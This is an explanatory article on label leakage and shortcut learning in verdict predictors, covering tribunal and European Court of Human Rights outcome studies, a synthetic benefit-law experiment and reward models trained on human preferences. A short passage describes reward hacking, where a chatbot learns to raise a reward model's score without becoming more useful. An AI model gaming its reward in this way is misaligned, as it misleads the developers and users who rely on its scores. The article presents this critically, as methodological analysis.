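# Label leakage and shortcuts in models that predict human judgments

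## What does it mean to predict a human verdict for the wrong reasons?

A verdict predictor is a machine-learning model that predicts a decision made by a person or court, such as "violation" or "answer A is better". Researchers build these models to study courts and forecast lawsuits, and AI companies use them in place of human raters when training chatbots. A predictor can match human verdicts much of the time without using the grounds on which people should reach them.

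UK employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, provide a clear example. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used 13,253 published tribunal judgments, covering 33,158 separate claims, to train models to output whether the claimant won, lost, or got some other result, such as an order for more evidence. The models received a short description of the claim (such as "discrimination due to age") and a summary of the facts. A language model had condensed this summary from the tribunal's own account, which was written after the decision in a document meant to justify it. The language model was instructed to leave out the outcome, but traces remained. Law PhD students checked 1,128 of the claims, and for 289 (25.6%) at least one of two students found that the input revealed the outcome. For example, a summary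 might include the phrase "failed to" in describing what the claimant had not established, or even state that the claim "was struck out". A model that picks up such phrases will often name the winner correctly, but it will be little help to a worker who is deciding whether to sue, because no judgment exists yet.

Post-hoc text is a case description written after the verdict. Outcome classification uses such text to sort decided cases, while outcome forecasting uses only material that existed before the decision.

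### How a predictor learns, and how researchers score it

A verdict predictor learns from examples that each pair an input, such as the text of a case, with a label, the verdict. Researchers split the examples into a training set and a held-out test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs better match the training labels. The researchers then run the model on the test set and compare its outputs with the real verdicts. Watson and colleagues kept all the claims from any one judgment in the same set, because a model could otherwise have learned about a test claim from another claim in the same case.

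The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases that the model gets right. It can flatter a poor model when some outcomes are much more common than others. In the tribunal data claimants lost 48.8% of claims, won 39.5% and got another result in 11.7%, so a program that prints "loss" every time has an accuracy of 48.8% without using the input at all. Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each outcome it combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's "loss" labels that were real losses, and recall is the share of real losses that the model labelled "loss". The combination is

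F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the outcomes, so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. The program that always prints "loss" has a precision of 0.488 and a recall of 1 on losses, which gives an F1 of about 0.66. On wins and on other results its F1 is zero. The average is 0.22.

The best model in the tribunal study scored 0.623. Watson and colleagues also trained a model only on 200 three-word phrases, 4% of the vocabulary, that a language model had flagged as giving away the outcome, and it scored 0.561. The law PhD students, who worked from the same summaries and claim descriptions, scored about 0.51.

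Predicting preferences works in much the same way. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two language models, offered $100,000 in prizes for predicting which answer users would prefer. Entrants trained their models on more than 55,000 conversations, and the organisers kept the test set hidden. A reward model does a similar job in a form that is handier for training chatbots: it takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a score. Developers train it on preference pairs, meaning two answers to the same prompt with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, also use. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

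P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training raises the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

Nothing in either procedure refers to *why* the person decided as they did. Any feature that helps the outputs match the labels will do.

### Merits, leaks and shortcuts

The merits are the grounds on which the human judge should decide, or the grounds the judge gives for the decision. Lawyers often use the word more narrowly. Watson and colleagues asked their annotators to separate claims that "succeeded on merits" from claims that succeeded for procedural reasons, such as the employer not responding in time. In the wider sense, a missed deadline is also part of the merits, because the tribunal's rules require it to consider deadlines. For someone comparing two chatbot answers, the merits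 are the criteria in the rating instructions, such as correctness.

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, defined leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". In practice this is mostly a matter of timing, since a feature is legitimate only if it would be available when someone needs the prediction. Sharma (2026) restates the definition in those terms in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. The model would not have that information for a new patient, and if it did, the prediction would be trivial. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) gives a case closer to the tribunal's "facts",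 in which a model learns from radiology images together with notes that people wrote about them. The notes will be missing in real use because the tool is meant to save people from writing them.

For a model that predicts verdicts, label leakage is information in the input that contains the verdict or exists only because someone already knew it.

A leak can make a model appear to predict better even when the feature carrying it is meaningless. Sharma added a meaningless category to each of eight datasets, then replaced each category with the average outcome of its members, test cases included. This raised a simple model's ROC-AUC (its chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) by 5.87 percentage points when a category held about two cases, and by 0.61 points when it held fifty. The gain shrank because a test case's own outcome makes up roughly half of the average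 in a category of two, but only a fiftieth in a category of fifty. Sharma did not test features recorded after the outcome, which are the tribunal's problem, and warns that leaks outside controlled experiments can have far larger effects.

Shortcut learning is a broader idea than label leakage. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. This shortcut did not depend on a leaked diagnosis, since the token was on the scan before any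 doctor looked at it.

Geirhos and colleagues contrast the shortcut with the "intended solution", but concede that which rule is intended depends on the observer. For verdicts, we can at least appeal to the merits. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the verdict in the available data but is not part of the merits and may fail elsewhere. Leaked phrases are shortcuts, and so are many features that were in the file from the start. Many of those are identity cues, which are features that reveal who judged, who was judged or who wrote the text. Examples include a judge's name and a turn of phrase typical of one chatbot.

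### Three questions to ask of a feature

One test is whether a feature existed before the verdict in the form the model receives it. For example, an employer may have skipped a disciplinary hearing a year before the tribunal ruled, but the sentence in the judgment that reports this was written later, and the tribunal may have included it because it explains the result. The choice to include even a true and relevant fact can therefore leak information about the verdict.

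In practice, it is hard to separate phrases that leak the verdict from information available before it. The tribunal study counted "unauthorised deduction from" as a leak, but the phrase looks a lot like the ordinary name of a claim for unpaid wages, which the worker could have written on the first form. Watson and colleagues had a law professor and a law PhD candidate independently classify a sample of 30 phrases. The two agreed on 73%, and the language model that had drawn up the list agreed with the professor on only 53%. Some of the phrase-only model's score of 0.561 probably comes from information that a real forecaster would have had.

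Data cannot settle whether a feature belongs to the merits. For a court, the answer comes from the law, and for a rater, it comes from the instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that whether a model may legitimately use a feature depends on the problem, and that judging this takes knowledge of the field.

Whether a feature influences human judges is a causal question, so a correlation can't settle it. A better test is a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of an input but keeps its merits the same. If people's verdicts change with the feature, it influences them. Researchers can easily edit chatbot answers this way, but they can't rerun a real hearing with a different claimant, so the evidence about courts is usually less direct.

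The answers separate four kinds of cue.

| Kind of cue | Existed before the verdict? | Part of the merits? | Moves the judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked outcome | No | No | No, it follows from the verdict |
| Mere correlate | Yes | No | No |
| Improper influence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proper ground | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Was struck out" in a summary of the facts is a leaked outcome. Preference data can have the same fault. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between about 1,400 users and 21 language models, the users scored the answers themselves. A predictor that received those scores as part of its input would have the verdict in numerical form. (Verhoeven and colleagues put the gap between the scores into the training objective, where it does no such harm.)

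A feature can predict a verdict without influencing it. Suppose one regional office of a tribunal receives many weak claims, and its case numbers all start with the same two digits. The digits would then predict losses, even though judges ignore them. Technical jargon seems to be a similar correlate in preference data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that when only one answer in a training pair used jargon, annotators had picked it just 54.4% of the time. They then edited answers to make pairs that differed mainly in jargon. On these pairs, reward models favoured jargon far more than people did, and their preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time.

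An improper influence does sway the verdict. For example, a judge may be slower to believe witnesses of one nationality, and a model could predict that judge's rulings better by using nationality. The preference example is more debatable. In the same training data, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. On edited pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of cases, so the models' preference here seems to be largely a human preference too. Whether it is improper depends on what the raters had to judge. If they were asked which answer is more accurate, layout is irrelevant, but if they were asked which is more useful, a list may be a real advantage and therefore a proper reason to prefer an answer.

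Proper grounds for a verdict are the easy case. For example, a claim may have arrived after the deadline, or one answer may explain how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes while the other says only that exercise "supports health". A judge can ignore a proper ground, in which case it does not help predict that judge's verdict.

Identity cues can fall into more than one category. A judge's name may predict losses because that judge gets weaker cases, or because the judge is harsher than others on the same facts. Similarly, Verhoeven and colleagues found that in PRISM, the identity of the language model behind an answer was the strongest determinant of how their reward models performed. They treat this as a shortcut that does not cause human preference. But they used statistical attribution rather than editing the inputs, and some of those language models may have written better answers.

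### What goes wrong when the reasons are wrong

The most obvious consequence is that the model's predictions fail in use. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, cites a sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic released to hospitals across the United States. The tool's measured performance was inflated because one of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, a common treatment for sepsis. The problem is widespread in research on courts. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists a review of 171 papers in law, of which 156 had leakage or related faults. According to Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, the few papers that actually forecast verdicts report much lower accuracy.

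Researchers can also draw false conclusions about judges. When a model predicts verdicts well from "the facts", they may infer that judges respond to facts more than to legal argument, but the model's accuracy is no evidence for this if the court wrote up the facts to fit its ruling. Comparisons between people and machines can mislead too. The tribunal models outscored law PhD students, and Watson and colleagues warn against taking this for superior legal reasoning.

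A reward model's error carries over to the chatbot that developers train on its scores. The chatbot learns to produce whatever raises the score, so if jargon raises it, users get more jargon. Researchers call it reward hacking when the scores rise but the answers become no more useful to readers.

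## Why can a highly accurate predictor have learned the wrong rule?

With real verdicts it is hard to prove that a model has learned the wrong rule, because nobody can write down the right one in full. Trevor Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided the problem by inventing a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. ("Open texture" is a term for legal concepts whose boundaries are unclear in advance.) A claimant qualified only by meeting all six of these conditions:

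1. The claimant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

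A computer program generated claims, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 noise values, and labelled them by this rule. Bench-Capon trained three small neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, on 2,400 claims, half of which qualified. On 2,000 new claims, the networks were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time, respectively.

Bench-Capon then took claims that met the other five conditions and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks' outputs stayed close to "entitled" at every age. The third network, which was the least accurate, did respond to age, but its threshold was far too low and was 15 years higher for men instead of five. In a similar check on distance and patient type, the output of all three networks stayed close to "entitled" throughout. The networks had scored about 99% while making almost no use of two of the six conditions.

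### How a rule with two conditions missing scores 99%

This happened because of how the program made the claims that did not qualify. For each condition, it built 200 claims that failed it and filled in the remaining facts at random, so most of these claims failed several conditions at once.

Bench-Capon assumes that a random claim fails any given condition half the time. A rule that checks only whether the claimant is the patient's spouse will therefore reject 700 of the 1,200 bad claims, made up of the 200 built to fail that condition and, by chance, half of the other 1,000. A rule with two conditions catches 1,000 bad claims, one with three catches 1,125, and one with four catches 1,175. Since the four-condition rule also accepts every good claim, it makes only 25 mistakes in 2,400 and is about 99% accurate.

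Even this probably overstates the penalty for leaving out age and distance. In a later replication, which used capital values from £0 to £10,000, a random claim fails the contribution condition 81% of the time and the capital condition 70% of the time. At those rates, age or distance decides the outcome in only about six of 2,400 claims. A rule without them is 99.8% accurate, so adding them during training would improve accuracy very little.

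To check the explanation, Bench-Capon tested the networks on a set of claims in which each bad claim failed exactly one condition. Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. A rule that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored the other two would have scored 83%, so the networks were probably also making mistakes on some of those four.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on single-failure claims. The deepest network never got much above 80%, but the other two reached about 98% on such claims, and their outputs now depended on both age and distance. The age thresholds were still wrong, at about 45 for women and 50 for men. On the original test, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25%, the same as before retraining, so nobody could have told from that score alone that the rule had changed.

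### The experiment repeated with modern tools

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with current software. They ran everything 50 times, and they added training sets of 50,000 claims in case the original result came from a shortage of data. They also built test sets that isolate a single condition. In the age test, for example, every claim meets the other five conditions, so a network can do well only if it has learned the age rule. These are the average scores for the network with one hidden layer:

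| Training claims | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half the claims in the distance test qualify, so an accuracy of 50.1% is about what random guessing would score. In the age test, 57.5% of the claims do not qualify, so answering "not entitled" every time would have been more accurate than the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, which scored 52.1%. The networks with more layers showed the same pattern.

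More ordinary data helped a little. By the same arithmetic as before, 50,000 ordinary claims contain roughly 117 in which age or distance decides the outcome, compared with six in the smaller set. Changing the kind of data helped far more. The networks learned more about age and distance from 2,400 single-failure claims than from 50,000 ordinary ones. But at both dataset sizes, the network with the worse rule scored higher on the ordinary test, so a researcher who chose between the two by that score would have kept the wrong one.

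The networks could learn the two conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the law to age and distance alone and removed the noise, networks scored about 98% or better on both isolating tests, even with ordinary training data.

They also tested a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must repair damage caused by a wrongful act. These rules reduce to ten yes-or-no facts, so only 1,024 different cases are possible. With 5,000 training cases, enough to cover the possibilities, the networks were perfect or nearly perfect. With 500, which covered about 35% of the possible cases, they still scored 98% to 99% on the ordinary test. They scored 91% to 94% on cases that depended only on imputability (whether the act can be attributed to the person), where predicting "must repair" every time would score 87.5%. The paper reports that the deepest network wrongly predicted a duty to repair in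 87.5% of the cases where imputability was missing. The network's 91.5% accuracy on this test implies that the figure was at most 68%, but even that error rate would mean it had learned the condition poorly.

A list of which inputs matter does not reliably reveal such faults. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), the same researchers applied SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, SHAP correctly showed that sex and patient type had little effect. For the network trained on 50,000, it showed that patient type and distance had a large effect, but that network scored only 64.4% on the distance test because it used the right facts in the wrong way.

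*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023) extends the method to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had already broken the article into 32 factors and five issues, all of which must be satisfied for a violation. Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases from this structure and scored networks on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. A network scored 99.5 on ordinary cases, but 93.1 and 94.9 on tests of the two most complex issues. After training on cases where each non-violation failed just one issue, those two scores rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and the ordinary score to 99.9. The tailored data also helped when training cases were few, had missing facts, or had up to about 30% of their facts wrong.

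But building such data requires knowing the rule. Steging and colleagues concede that a program that applies the law directly would outperform their networks if the law were fully known.

### Many rules can fit the same cases

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. If the procedure responds only to that score, nothing in it favours the model with the right rule. In their experiments, models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training had similar held-out scores but gave different results on tests designed to probe their behaviour.

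The benefit networks fit this description only in part. The full rule and the four-condition rule score almost the same on ordinary claims, but which one the networks learned was not a matter of chance. Over 50 repetitions with 2,400 ordinary claims, the distance score stayed close to 50%. This is probably because neither distance nor patient type predicts anything alone. Living near the hospital helps one claimant and disqualifies another, so a network's predictions don't improve until it combines the two facts correctly.

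More data can help when the informative cases are rare, as they were here, but not when they never occur. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited single digits, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time, as often as a rule based on hue would.

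They also prove that no amount of data of the same kind removes this risk. Suppose two rules agree on everything that can appear in the data but disagree on a share *d* of the edited inputs. A learner sees the same data whichever rule is true, so it produces the same model either way. That model cannot match both rules where they disagree, so its expected error on the edited inputs is at least *d*/2 for at least one of them.

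The problem also arises in physics, where the true law is known. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When the researchers derived a force law from the model's force predictions, they got a nonsensical formula instead of Newton's.

### When the shortcut fits better than the merits

In the benefit experiment, the true rule was at least as accurate as any rival. When the text leaks the label, a rule based on the true grounds for the judgment can be less accurate than one based on the leak, as in the following invented example.

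A court finds a violation in half of its cases. One fact that belongs to the merits, such as whether a detention exceeded the legal limit, matches the verdict 80% of the time. A clerk also adds a phrase to the case summary after the decision. The phrase appears in 95% of violation cases and 5% of the others, so its presence or absence matches the verdict 95% of the time. Suppose the two cues make their errors independently. In 1,000 held-out cases we would expect:

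| | Merit cue matches verdict | Merit cue does not match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase matches verdict | 760 | 190 |
| Phrase does not match | 40 | 10 |

A model that uses the phrase gets 950 cases right, and a model that uses the merit cue gets 800. Anyone who chooses by held-out accuracy will pick the first model, and a larger test set will make them more confident in that choice.

The most accurate rule that uses both cues still always gives the verdict the phrase indicates. The phrase gives odds of 19 to 1 and the merit cue gives odds of 4 to 1, so when they conflict, the combined odds are 19 to 4 in favor of the phrase's verdict. The merit cue can change only how confident the model is in that verdict.

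If the same model is used on 1,000 undecided cases, none will contain the phrase, because no clerk has added it yet. The model treats the phrase's absence as strong evidence of no violation, although it now carries no information about the outcome. The merit cue is too weak to outweigh it, so the model predicts "no violation" in all 1,000 cases and is right in about 500. The merit cue alone would still get about 800 right.

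D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this sort of conflict from underspecification. In their medical example of such a conflict, a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The most accurate model on such images has to use the ink, because the doctors may have known things that the image does not show. The distinction matters when fixing a model. If the problem is underspecification, a better rule need not reduce held-out accuracy, but in the court example it reduces accuracy on the old test by 15 points.

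### Is accuracy enough if future cases resemble past ones?

The rule a model has learned does not matter under three conditions. New cases must come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, including the way people produce the text. The test set must be large enough, and the user must care only about the average error rate. Then 95% accuracy on 1,000 held-out cases means roughly 94% to 96% on new ones, whatever rule the model uses. For example, a researcher sorting an archive of old judgments by outcome can rely on the clerk's phrase.

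The resemblance must be close, though, because a change in the proportions of cases is enough to break the guarantee. Two rules can differ in accuracy by at most the share of cases on which they give different answers. For the full benefit rule and the four-condition rule, that share is about 0.2% of ordinary claims but 16.7% of single-failure claims, even though every single-failure claim could also have appeared among the ordinary ones. Bench-Capon thought real claims might well look more like the single-failure set, since people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply. But this depends on claimants understanding the conditions, and Bench-Capon did not think the argument was conclusive.

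In the court example we can say exactly how much change is too much. If a share *s* of future cases is undecided, the phrase model's accuracy is

0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.5 × *s*

which falls below the merit cue's 0.80 once *s* exceeds one third. For outcome forecasting *s* is 1, because every case is undecided.

A cue can also remain in the data and stop predicting. For example, case numbers that reveal a tribunal's regional office would stop predicting losses if the tribunal began to assign claims to offices at random. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting cost. Let *y* be the true outcome, *h* the model's output, and *h̄* the average of that output over the values of the shortcut, with the merits held fixed. If the shortcut carries no information about *y* beyond the merits in the new cases, then

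average of (*h* − *y*)² = average of (*h̄* − *y*)² + average of (*h* − *h̄*)²

The last term is the error that the shortcut adds, and it is above zero whenever the shortcut still affects the output. If the cue keeps some of its predictive value, the argument applies only to the part it has lost. The formula also does not capture the clerk's phrase, which is absent from undecided cases. In those cases the last term is zero, and the damage appears in the first term because the model outputs the same verdict for every case.

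Using a model can change the cases it scores. Claimants who learn what a benefit model responds to can adjust their claims. Training a chatbot on a reward model's scores pushes the chatbot toward answers unlike the ones that raters compared, so the reward model's accuracy on the old comparisons is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new answers.

Even if nothing changes, average accuracy does not show who bears the errors. The four-condition rule misjudges everyone who fails only on age or distance, and no one else. Whether 99.8% accuracy is good enough therefore depends on what the decision is for. Bench-Capon argued that a legal decision needs a justification as well as a good success rate, and later raised a similar objection to studies that predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights.

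## How did the verdict get into the inputs of court-outcome studies?

Courts publish judgments but seldom the claim forms, witness statements and written arguments that came before them. Researchers who want thousands of cases therefore usually take their description of each case from the judgment that decided it.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg rules on complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments suited outcome prediction because they are free online and follow a fixed layout. *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 cases to train models to output "violation" or "no violation". Of these, 250 concerned Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 concerned Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 concerned Article 8 (private and family life). Half the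 cases for each article were violations, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A judgment sets out the procedure, the "circumstances of the case", the relevant national law, the legal arguments and the ruling, in that order. The researchers' software split each judgment into these parts and discarded the ruling. It then counted how often the 2,000 most common sequences of one to four words appeared in each part. A support vector machine, a simple classifier, gave each sequence a weight for or against "violation" and added up the weights. The researchers also grouped sequences that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". They trained on 90% of the cases and tested on the other 10%, repeating this with different test cases until every case had been tested.

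The circumstances section and the topics together gave the best average accuracy, 79%. The circumstances section alone gave 76%, and the legal arguments alone gave 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for the view that judges respond more to facts than to legal rules.

Their other results make this hard to accept. The procedure section contains little about the alleged violation, mostly details such as the applicant's name and country and the course of the proceedings, yet it gave 73% accuracy. And 360 of the 584 cases had no section of legal arguments, so a low score for that section is to be expected. Aletras and colleagues attribute the missing sections to complaints that the Court declared inadmissible, which count as non-violations. That can't be the full explanation, because 162 Article 3 cases lacked the section and only 125 Article 3 cases were non-violations.

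### The court wrote the facts

Aletras and colleagues knew that the Court had written the circumstances section itself, and they warned that its wording might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They wanted it as a stand-in for the applications and briefs, which they could not get, and they gave three reasons for thinking it was good enough:

- The Court has limited powers to investigate, so it usually takes its account of the facts from national courts.
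- The Court cannot openly admit to bias, so it has to write in a neutral way.
- The parties seldom dispute the facts in this section, only their legal significance.

Even so, they called the section a crude proxy. They claimed only that the method could also predict outcomes from applications and briefs if judgments resemble those documents closely enough.

The first draft was less careful. It claimed to use only text available to the judges before they made any decision, according to the referees' reports in PeerJ's *Review History*. One referee called it "dangerously naive" to treat the facts section as an objective record. The revised version gave the three reasons, and the referee answered each of them. If the Court relies on national courts for the facts, the referee argued, a forecaster should use the national courts' accounts. A neutral tone does not help much, in the referee's view,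 because open bias is the smaller problem. The people who write up the facts also help to reach the legal conclusion, and they quite rationally emphasise the facts that matter to it, which they can do even when the parties agree on every fact.

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, made the same objection more bluntly. They compared the study to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional report on what was on the judge's plate at breakfast. They also noted that a judge writing up the facts can cherry-pick (highlight facts that support the ruling) and lemon-drop (leave out facts that don't). Lemon-dropping is harder to clean from the data because it leaves no phrase to delete.

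Pasquale and Cashwell also objected to the choice of cases. The Court rejects the great majority of applications, largely on procedural grounds, and does not report them. In 2015, single judges rejected about 78,700 applications, while the Court gave 891 judgments on the merits. A dataset without the rejected applications leaves out many of the cases in which a legal rule decided the outcome, which is a problem for a study of whether facts or law matter more.

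Bench-Capon's later objection was about explanation. Aletras and colleagues explained their models by listing the most frequent words in the most predictive topics. One list for violations of Article 6 included "court", "applicant", "January", "February" and "September". Although the most frequent words in a topic need not be the ones that made it predictive, this list gives no legal argument for finding a violation.

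The balanced classes also make 79% hard to interpret. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, trained models for 12 articles of the Convention and tested them on judgments with the real mix of outcomes. The models were right 68.8% of the time, while always predicting the more common past outcome for each article was right 86.7% of the time. This comparison is harsh, because the simple rule would miss nearly every non-violation and the models were trained on balanced data, which doesn't reflect how common violations are. Still, it shows that accuracy on a balanced dataset reveals little about performance on a real caseload.

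A data-processing error also let the verdict into the inputs. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021) report in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that some of the Court's arguments referring to the outcome had stayed in the input of the 2016 study and made its results too optimistic. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had corrected this error and averaged 75% accuracy over nine articles, compared with 79% in the 2016 study. The two studies used different cases and articles, so the error may not account for the whole difference.

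### Identification, classification and forecasting

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022) distinguishes outcome identification, outcome classification and outcome forecasting, all of which researchers had called prediction. Identification means finding the verdict in a text that contains it. In classification, researchers first remove any reference to the verdict. Aletras and colleagues designed a classification study, but wherever the Court's references to the outcome stayed in the text, the task became partly identification.

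Identification and classification both have uses. Watson and colleagues used identification when they had a language model extract the outcomes of 32,030 tribunal claims from the judgments, which they needed to train their models. Classification may help legal researchers find which facts tend to go with which rulings.

Researchers sometimes train on older judgments and test on newer ones. This is a stricter test than a random split, but it is still classification if the text describing the newer cases also comes from their judgments.

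A forecast can still include some of what a judge wrote. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) makes a new forecast at every document in a lawsuit. The inputs include earlier rulings in the same case, such as a judge's decision to resolve part of it without a trial, because a lawyer would know about those rulings at that point. Including the same ruling in a forecast dated the day before it would be a leak.

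### The same cases before and after judgment

To measure how much the source of the text matters, Medvedeva and colleagues paired two texts about each case. The Court wrote the first when it "communicated" the case to the government concerned, which it does for roughly 15–20% of applications, often years before it rules. In this text, the Court summarises the facts as the applicant describes them and asks the government questions, for instance whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman treatment. The second text is the facts section that the Court wrote when it decided the case.

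They trained one set of models on the early documents and another on the later facts sections, with the same cases in both. In each run they trained on older cases and tested on those decided in a single later year. One model was a support vector machine that used sequences of one to five words. The others were H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, which are neural networks that had already learned from large amounts of text. These are the macro-F1 scores, with the score on facts from the final ruling first and the score on the early document second:

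| Test year | Word sequences | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.64 |
| 2019 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| 2020 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.64 usually quoted for this study's best model is correct, but it comes from H-BERT's most extreme year. In the three years before, H-BERT's drop was between 0.16 and 0.18. The neural networks beat the simpler model on the final rulings in every year except 2020, but they had almost no advantage on the early documents.

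The neural networks' scores on the 2019 cases, 0.90 and 0.92, are also suspicious because the networks read mainly the part of the facts section with the least about the merits. The facts sections averaged about 2,000 words, but LEGAL-BERT could read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and H-BERT could read only the start of the first eight paragraphs, up to 1,024 tokens. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening paragraphs generally cover the applicant and the procedure, and that the events behind the complaint tend to come later.

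One possible explanation is the type of document. The researchers labelled complaints "no violation" if the Court had rejected them as inadmissible on their merits. The Court issues those rejections as decisions, not as full judgments, and it may open the two kinds of document with different stock phrases. If so, the opening of a decision would be enough for a model to predict "no violation" correctly. Medvedeva and colleagues did not examine this possibility. The early documents could not reveal the outcome in this way, because the Court had written them all in the same form.

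For the 2020 cases, H-BERT recognised 92% of the non-violations from the final rulings but only 38% of the violations. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the length of the texts, their vocabulary, the mix of countries and the Court's policies, and found none. Models that used the early documents did about as well on the same 509 cases as on cases from other years. This suggests that something had changed in the text of the rulings rather than in the cases. Such a change could hurt a model that relied on the Court's habits of wording, but nobody has shown that this is what happened.

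### Is the gap all leakage?

The early document gives only the applicant's side. The final facts section is written after the government has replied and the Court has investigated, and it covers both sides. Even if a neutral clerk wrote that section without knowing the outcome, it would contain more of the merits than the early document and should predict the ruling better.

To test whether the extra length of the final facts sections explained the gap, Medvedeva and colleagues cut text from the middle of each section until it was about as long as the early document. The word-sequence model then scored 0.77, 0.83 and 0.61 for 2018, 2019 and 2020, so overall it did no worse than before. They took this as a sign that the ruling affects how the Court formulates the facts. But a shortened section can still include the government's side, so the test rules out length as the explanation but doesn't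 rule out information that the early document lacks.

Some of their results do suggest that the early documents lacked information. On those documents for 2019, the word-sequence model had an F1 of 0.73 for violations and only 0.57 for non-violations, as we would expect if the government's defence was absent. Part of that difference arises because violations were more common in the test set. On the final rulings, the two scores were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.80.

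The same thing can happen where there is no verdict to leak. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study by Branting and others of misconduct complaints against American lawyers, in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate. The best F1 was 0.52 with the text of the complaint alone, and 0.70 when the models also had the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations. These codes may still leak some of the decision, because staff may already be forming a view about whether to pursue a complaint as they code it.

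*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) provides more direct evidence that judges' wording reveals outcomes. It used a language model to extract the facts from court documents, leaving out everything from the ruling onwards, and tested how well the framing of those facts alone separated won cases from lost ones. At the trial stage, where a judge had written the findings after deciding, the ROC-AUC was between 0.66 and 0.72. For complaints written by plaintiffs, it was between 0.54 and 0.57, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Cases that reach trial differ from those that don't, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Framing alone also did clearly worse than models that used the full text of the facts, so most of the predictive information was probably outside the framing.

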